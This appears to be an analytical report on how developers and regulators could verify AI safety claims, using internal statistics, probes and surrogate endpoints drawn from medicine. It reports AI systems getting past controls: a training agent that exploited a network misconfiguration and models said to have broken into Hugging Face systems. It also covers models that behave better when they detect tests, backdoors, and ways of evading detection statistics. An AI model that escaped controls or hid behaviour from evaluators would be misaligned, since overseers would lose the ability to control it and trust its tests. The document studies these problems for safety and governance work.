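At the research stage, OpenAI argues that its safeguards would contain a model that misbehaved, so it doesn't have to show that the model has no hidden objectives. It tests those safeguards by having its strongest models try to break through them. Real incidents also provide evidence. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a network misconfiguration, which no statistic of the model's weights would have revealed. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added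 two independent barriers.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and further automated investigation. Like other probes that run during use, these probes support claims about monitoring, not about the model's underlying tendencies.

OpenAI also evaluates monitorability, which includes whether a model that intends to cheat reveals this in its chain of thought, and publishes the results in its system cards. The chain of thought can reveal more than the final answer, but it is still text that the model produces. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI's newest account of its methods, groups them into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

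### Anthropic's correction for evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used activations to correct a behavioural test. The forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Researchers identified a direction in the model's activations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, then suppressed it during automated audits. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above that of the older Claude Opus 4.5, tested without suppression, but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects.

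This suggests that the ordinary audit made the model look somewhat better than it was. The corrected result still comes from a behavioural test, and it is only as good as the direction the researchers found. If the model also recognises tests in some other way, suppressing that direction removes only part of the problem. A statistic such as α could not serve the same purpose, because it doesn't show what the model represents on a particular input.

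Other organisations also treat evaluation awareness as a serious problem. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results hard to interpret. METR recommended further investigation in its own review. An outside assessor without access to the model's activations could not apply Anthropic's correction.

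Delaney and colleagues also use internal evidence in a supporting role in their proposed standard for risk reports. They want developers to report on a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Evidence about motive includes interpretability results, tests that tempt the model to misbehave, cases of cheating on tasks and logs of actual misbehaviour.

### Access for outside assessors

When a model's weights are not public, an assessor needs the developer's cooperation to compute a weight spectrum, and otherwise has to trust the developer's figures. Seth and Sankarapu find that the main outside evaluators usually work with a model's outputs and sometimes documents. The UK's AI Security Institute gets deeper access to some models when developers agree.

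Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not name weights or activations, but the wording about other technical means might cover them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many records of earlier runs and safety case documents.

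The published terms between OpenAI and Transluce do not mention weights or activations. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. These terms let outsiders judge how good OpenAI's behavioural tests are, but checking a claim about a model's weight spectrum or sharpness would require OpenAI to grant more access.

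### A survey of 21 governance instruments

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI governance rules now require claims that nobody can verify from behaviour. They surveyed 17 laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and added four other documents for comparison. For each document, they compared the access needed to verify the required claims with the access that outside evaluators normally have. They rated the document green if evaluators could already check the claims, amber if special arrangements could give them the necessary access, and red if that kind of access was not in wide use.

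Three were rated red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. Sixteen were amber, including Article 55, and one had no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify was partly green, because much of it covers properties that behavioural tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs.

The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu label both Article 55 and SB 53 as accepting behavioural tests plus documents, but rate one amber and the other red. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original texts. The European Code was not one of the four, so its label as purely behavioural is weak evidence of what it allows. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

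These laws may not require proof of absence. Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring developers to establish that their models have no hidden objectives, while Delaney and colleagues read it as requiring developers to describe how they manage risk and then do what they described. Seth and Sankarapu accept that many regulators may have chosen this kind of accountability deliberately, because full verification is impossible. In that case, developers can comply with the law, and the danger is that others mistake compliance for proof of safety. The central argument, about models that conceal a property during testing, does not depend on which reading is correct.

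### A pilot with probes and activation patching

Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to separate claims that behavioural tests can support from claims of absence, and to limit how much weight behavioural evidence is given for claims of absence. They also propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary arrangements under which outsiders test models before release.

One recommended method is activation patching, which tests whether part of a model contributes to a behaviour. Suppose a model refuses one request and answers another. Researchers run the first request again, but replace one component's activations with those recorded during the second. If the model now answers, that component probably contributes to the refusal.

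In their pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, for example that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons. It then has to support the claim in three ways:

| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model's activations reveal whether a prompt calls for a refusal | AUC of at least 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes the model refuse less | A drop of at least 1.5 standard deviations in the refusal rate |
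| Comparison before and after training | The mechanism appeared during safety training | Any increase above zero |

If the refusal rate normally varied with a standard deviation of four percentage points, disabling the components would have to lower it by at least six points. An outside verifier would repeat the analyses within a fixed computing budget, in a secure computing environment that kept the weights sealed. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. An independent body could set the minimum results so that developers and verifiers could not agree on easier ones.

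Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and limited patching feasible today for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models above 405 billion parameters remains a goal, because secure environments cannot yet run models that large without excessive cost. Comparing a model before and after training would also require its original weights, which developers may refuse to share for competitive reasons.

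However, the pilot would not cover the claims that motivate it, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on held-out examples. An ordinary test can already measure how often a model refuses. Internal evidence could also show that the refusals depend on an identifiable mechanism, which might give more confidence that they will continue in new situations, but it would not show that the model has no hidden objective elsewhere.

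### Objections to the proposal

Seth and Sankarapu see a role for interpretability in governance, though they largely accept the objection that it is immature. They consider it necessary for verifying claims of absence but not yet sufficient. They cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes or random baselines, and they describe Google DeepMind's shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. For these reasons, they propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement, and they say that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if the pilot fails.

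The objection they consider strongest is that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. A probe can give the same result every time without tracking the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to produce reassuring internal patterns. They reply that three methods are harder to fool than one, but this is true only if the methods can fail independently. In the pilot, the verifier repeats all three using the developer's code, so a flaw in that code or in the choice of examples could affect them all.

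Supporters of AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned, argue that a developer with strong enough safeguards may not need to know whether a model has hidden objectives. OpenAI takes a similar approach during research. Seth and Sankarapu respond that this argument fails if the safeguards fail. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI models under evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. After such a failure, evidence about what a model is inclined to do becomes much more important.

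Seth and Sankarapu also say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or if pilots showed that probes and patching were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Bulut's backdoor experiment is weak evidence for the second result, because comparing outputs worked at least as well as reading the weight changes. But the experiment used neither probes nor patching, and its small models had not learned to recognise tests and behave differently during them.

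## Conditions for relying on an internal statistic

Neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act sets a standard that an internal statistic would have to meet. Medicine has worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial that counts strokes, fractures or deaths can take years, so researchers often substitute something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this substitute a surrogate endpoint.

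### How medicine decides that a marker can replace an outcome

The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate endpoint because many trials of different kinds of drug have shown that lowering it reduces strokes. A company can now measure blood pressure instead of strokes, and so test a new drug on fewer people and in less time.

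Irregular heartbeats turned out to be a bad surrogate for the risk of death after a heart attack. Survivors who have many of them are more likely to die of heart problems, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. But in a large trial of patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, *Final Report CAST Study*, 1991). *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker that correlates with good outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse.

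In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria meant to exclude such cases, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out. The marker must predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the marker must lead to an effect on the outcome. The most demanding criterion is that, once the marker's value is known, the choice of treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

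P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The heart drugs don't meet this condition. Patients who took them had fewer irregular heartbeats but died more often, so knowing that a patient took the drug changed the prediction. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. For example, measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through the marker requires assumptions that nobody can test.

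*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a more practical approach that uses many trials. Researchers record how much each treatment changed the marker and how much it changed the outcome, then check whether the two changes are correlated. A correlation among patients is not enough, because patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures even if improving the marker does nothing for the outcome. In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared after drug treatment before surgery had a 56% lower rate of relapse, other cancer events or death. But differences between treatments in how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on this outcome.

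A marker can be reliable for some treatments and fail for another, as bone density did for fluoride. In a four-year trial with 202 women, fluoride raised density in the lower spine by 35% compared with a placebo. However, the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 in the placebo group, and 72 non-spinal fractures, against 24. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), a review of the trials, also found no reduction in spinal fractures. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* explains that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle.

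Most other osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, analysed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. Among the 14 trials with suitable two-year data, differences in hip density explained 73% of the variation in the drugs' effects on spinal fractures (95% confidence interval 33% to 84%). They also calculated the smallest improvement in hip density that reliably predicts fewer fractures, known as the surrogate threshold effect. It was about 1.4 percentage points more than placebo for spinal fractures and about 2.0 points for fractures that cause symptoms.

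In December 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted the two-year change in hip bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) points out that this evidence supports comparisons between groups of patients but does not show whether a particular patient will have a fracture. A drug that works in a new way may also need further evidence.

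Regulators can accept a marker provisionally. The FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease early if a marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, then look to later trials for confirmation. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* leaves out markers whose expected benefit did not appear in those trials. Even a strong relationship can weaken as medicine changes. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in treatments' effects on survival across ten older trials, but only 46% across 22 trials analysed later. By then, patients had more treatments available after their disease worsened.

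### Tests for an internal statistic

In the AI case, the model corresponds to the patient, a change in training to the treatment, and harmful behaviour to the outcome. Most research on internal statistics has shown that models with better values of a statistic tend to be more accurate, which is equivalent to a correlation among patients. Larger models can do well on both measures, just as patients with milder disease do.

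The harder question is whether training changes that improve the statistic also make harmful behaviour less common, and whether this holds for many different changes. In Verma's experiments, replacing LayerNorm improved the models' average α at all five sizes but increased their ordinary error on new text. A safety case would need evidence of both kinds, because it concerns one model and developers keep changing how they train.

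Behavioural tests must meet the same standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation supports claims about real harm only if its results predict that harm in the setting where people will use the model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the medical comparison across trials to offline tests of language-model systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes many benchmarks as proxies of proxies, because their designers reduce safety to a set of scenarios and then reduce the model's answers to a score. A statistic validated only against such a score is one step further from the harm.

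The medical experience and the failures of existing statistics suggest four tests.

**Blind prediction on new model families.** Researchers should fix the formula and all its settings before anyone knows how the test models behave. These settings include where the tail starts for α and the size of the weight changes for sharpness. The models should come from families that played no part in developing the statistic. Testing many versions of one design is a poor substitute, because the statistic may fail on all of them for the same reason. If a statistic works in ten randomly chosen families, it could still fail in up to 26% of families, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 families without a failure. Researchers should also publish the result for the worst family, since an average can hide a family in which the statistic ranks models backwards.

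**A verdict based on the statistic should not change when the model's behaviour stays the same.** To test this, an assessor can rescale or reorder the model's units without changing its outputs, then recompute the statistic. If the verdict changes, a developer could change it in the same way. But a statistic that gave every model the same value would also pass this test, so the assessor also needs to test the statistic on pairs of models that differ in the harmful behaviour and in little else, such as the backdoored models and harmless controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained.

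**The assessor has to know the statistic's error rates for the specific harm**, meaning the share of harmful models that would pass and the share of harmless ones that would fail. These rates do not carry over from one harm to another, even when the harms are closely related. In Preen and Smith's image experiments, stable rank tracked overall privacy leakage closely but had no relation to the stricter measure.

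An internal statistic should resist optimisation. To test this, a team that knows the formula should try to build harmful models that pass. When a developer gains something from a good score, the relevant error rate is the rate among those models. For example, an attacker who knew Khilar's backdoor statistic could evade it.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how these error rates affect the value of a pass. Suppose 5% of candidate models have some dangerous property, and that 20% of the dangerous models and 80% of the others pass a check based on an internal statistic. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the first pass rate divided by the second, 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it:

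(5/95) × 0.25 = 1/76

This is a probability of 1 in 77, or about 1.3%. The same result follows from counting. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are not. Ten of the dangerous models and 760 of the others pass, so 10 of the 770 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.3%. Among the 230 models that fail, 40 are dangerous, or about 17%.

A pass makes the model about four times less likely to be dangerous, but this result depends on figures that would be uncertain in practice. If researchers estimated the 20% pass rate for dangerous models from a set of 50, ten of which passed, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The probability that a model is dangerous after a pass would then be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. The share of candidates that are dangerous matters more. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the probability after a pass would be 5.9%.

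Now suppose that every developer keeps training until the model passes, without removing the dangerous property. All 1,000 models pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 5%. The statistic may have been informative before anyone trained against it, but a pass no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Developers can weaken the evidence without training against the statistic. Suppose each developer trains five versions of its model and submits one that passes. If the dangerous property is present in every version and each version passes or fails independently, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of producing at least one passing version, and a harmless model almost always produces one. The probability that a submitted model is dangerous is then 3.4%, or 4.5% with ten versions. Developers who cite a passing score in a safety case therefore have to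 disclose how many versions they scored.

### Training methods that already target these statistics

Developers have ordinary reasons to optimise these quantities, because they hope to make their models more accurate. In 2020, Google researchers introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, which replaces the usual training loss with the highest loss near the current weights:

max L(w + δ) = L(w) + worst-case sharpness

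At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the best correction there, and applies it to the original weights. Training therefore minimises sharpness as well as loss. Nothing in the method identifies a backdoor in the training data as harmful, so it may produce a flatter model that still has the backdoor.

Weight spectra are under similar pressure because some training methods use them. Some methods set learning rates or weight decay from α, and Mason-Williams and colleagues list work that uses spectral statistics to improve optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. Their experiments with fixed spectra suggest that a developer of a small network can choose α almost freely, with some loss of accuracy.

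Developers can target an internal statistic in good faith. The doctors who prescribed fluoride wanted stronger bones, and they did increase bone density. To use sharpness or α in a safety case, an assessor would need to know whether the developer had used a training method that targets it, and would need error rates from models trained the same way.

### Reference models with known behaviour

Researchers can calculate an internal statistic's error rate only if they already know which models are dangerous. Bone density became a validated surrogate for fractures because past trials had recorded both. Researchers could not have learned how many fractures a drug prevents from density measurements alone, however precise. To validate an internal statistic, somebody similarly has to establish how at least a reference set of models actually behaves.

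Ordinary behavioural tests are a risky source of labels for tuning an internal statistic. If a model hides a dangerous property during the tests, researchers will label it harmless, and a statistic tuned to match those labels will miss the property too. Incidents during real use are more convincing evidence, but they come late, and a model without a recorded incident may still be dangerous.

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by planting the dangerous behaviour themselves. They then know the trigger and can confirm with a few trials that the behaviour is present. But a planted behaviour may not leave the same internal signs as one that arises by itself during training. Drug regulators have the same worry about drugs that work by new mechanisms. A reference set would therefore need behaviours planted in many different ways, along with any natural cases researchers could find.

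Labelling a model as harmless takes many trials when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* finds that safety evaluations are three orders of magnitude too small for rare categories of harm. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million failure-free trials, so showing this for each of 100 reference models would take about 300 million. An internal statistic could reduce the testing needed for later models, but only after these trials had been run.

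Collecting the data may be as hard as analysing them. IFP reports that validating bone density as a marker took 12 years, even though doctors had used it since the 1980s and all the data needed already existed. Companies held the trial results separately, and the project had only about $2 million, while a single large osteoporosis trial often costs more than $500 million. Every company could use the marker once it was validated, so none had much reason to pay for the validation. AI laboratories are in a similar position. Each keeps its own failed training runs and unreleased models, and a laboratory that validated a statistic would also benefit its competitors.

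### Error rates and validation for each role

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends matching the rigour of the evidence to how severe the harm would be, how many situations could lead to it, and how well people could control it. For an internal statistic, the rigour needed also depends on what would happen if the statistic were wrong.

If a statistic replaces behavioural tests, nothing else is left to catch its mistakes. In the invented example, the statistic alone might have to reduce the probability of danger from 5% to one in 10,000. If 80% of harmless models passed, at most about 0.15% of dangerous models could pass, instead of 20%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 2,000 dangerous reference models and having none pass. Those models would also have to represent the developer's architecture, training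 method and specific harm, and include attempts to defeat the statistic. Bulut, by comparison, tested his main detector on 47 fully fine-tuned models with a backdoor.

A statistic that adds to behavioural tests can have a much higher error rate, provided that it catches mistakes the tests miss. Suppose the behavioural tests also pass 20% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. A model that passes them has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. If the statistic's errors are independent of the tests' errors, passing both checks lowers this to about 0.3%. If the statistic always gives the same result as the tests, the chance stays at 1.3%. Kawaguchi sets a similar condition for new bone markers, which should predict fractures independently of density and other known risk factors. For AI models, the validation has to use dangerous models that pass the behavioural tests, because those are the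 cases where the statistic could help.

Screening has the lowest requirements, because a moderate correlation within the developer's own family of models is enough. In the invented example, a developer who first tested the 230 models that failed the check would reach 40 of the 50 dangerous ones, while testing 230 models at random would reach only about 12. The other ten dangerous models are among the 770 that passed, so the developer has to test every model it intends to release. The developer can keep checking the correlation by also testing a few randomly chosen models with good scores. It should start again after a major change in architecture or training, since weighted α ranked older ResNets perfectly but did poorly on newer ones.

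More false alarms are acceptable in a legal trigger than in a release decision, because crossing the threshold only leads to an evaluation or a report. With the invented figures, 190 of the 950 harmless models would face this extra work, which might be reasonable for a short report but not for months of outside testing. Missed dangerous models are a problem if the law has no other trigger. The statistic's value also has to be reproducible and hard to change without changing the model's behaviour. Training compute largely meets both conditions. A regulator could evaluate a random sample of models on the safe side of the threshold, as the FDA uses later trials to confirm a provisional marker. If dangerous models turned up there more often than expected, the regulator could move the threshold or drop the statistic.
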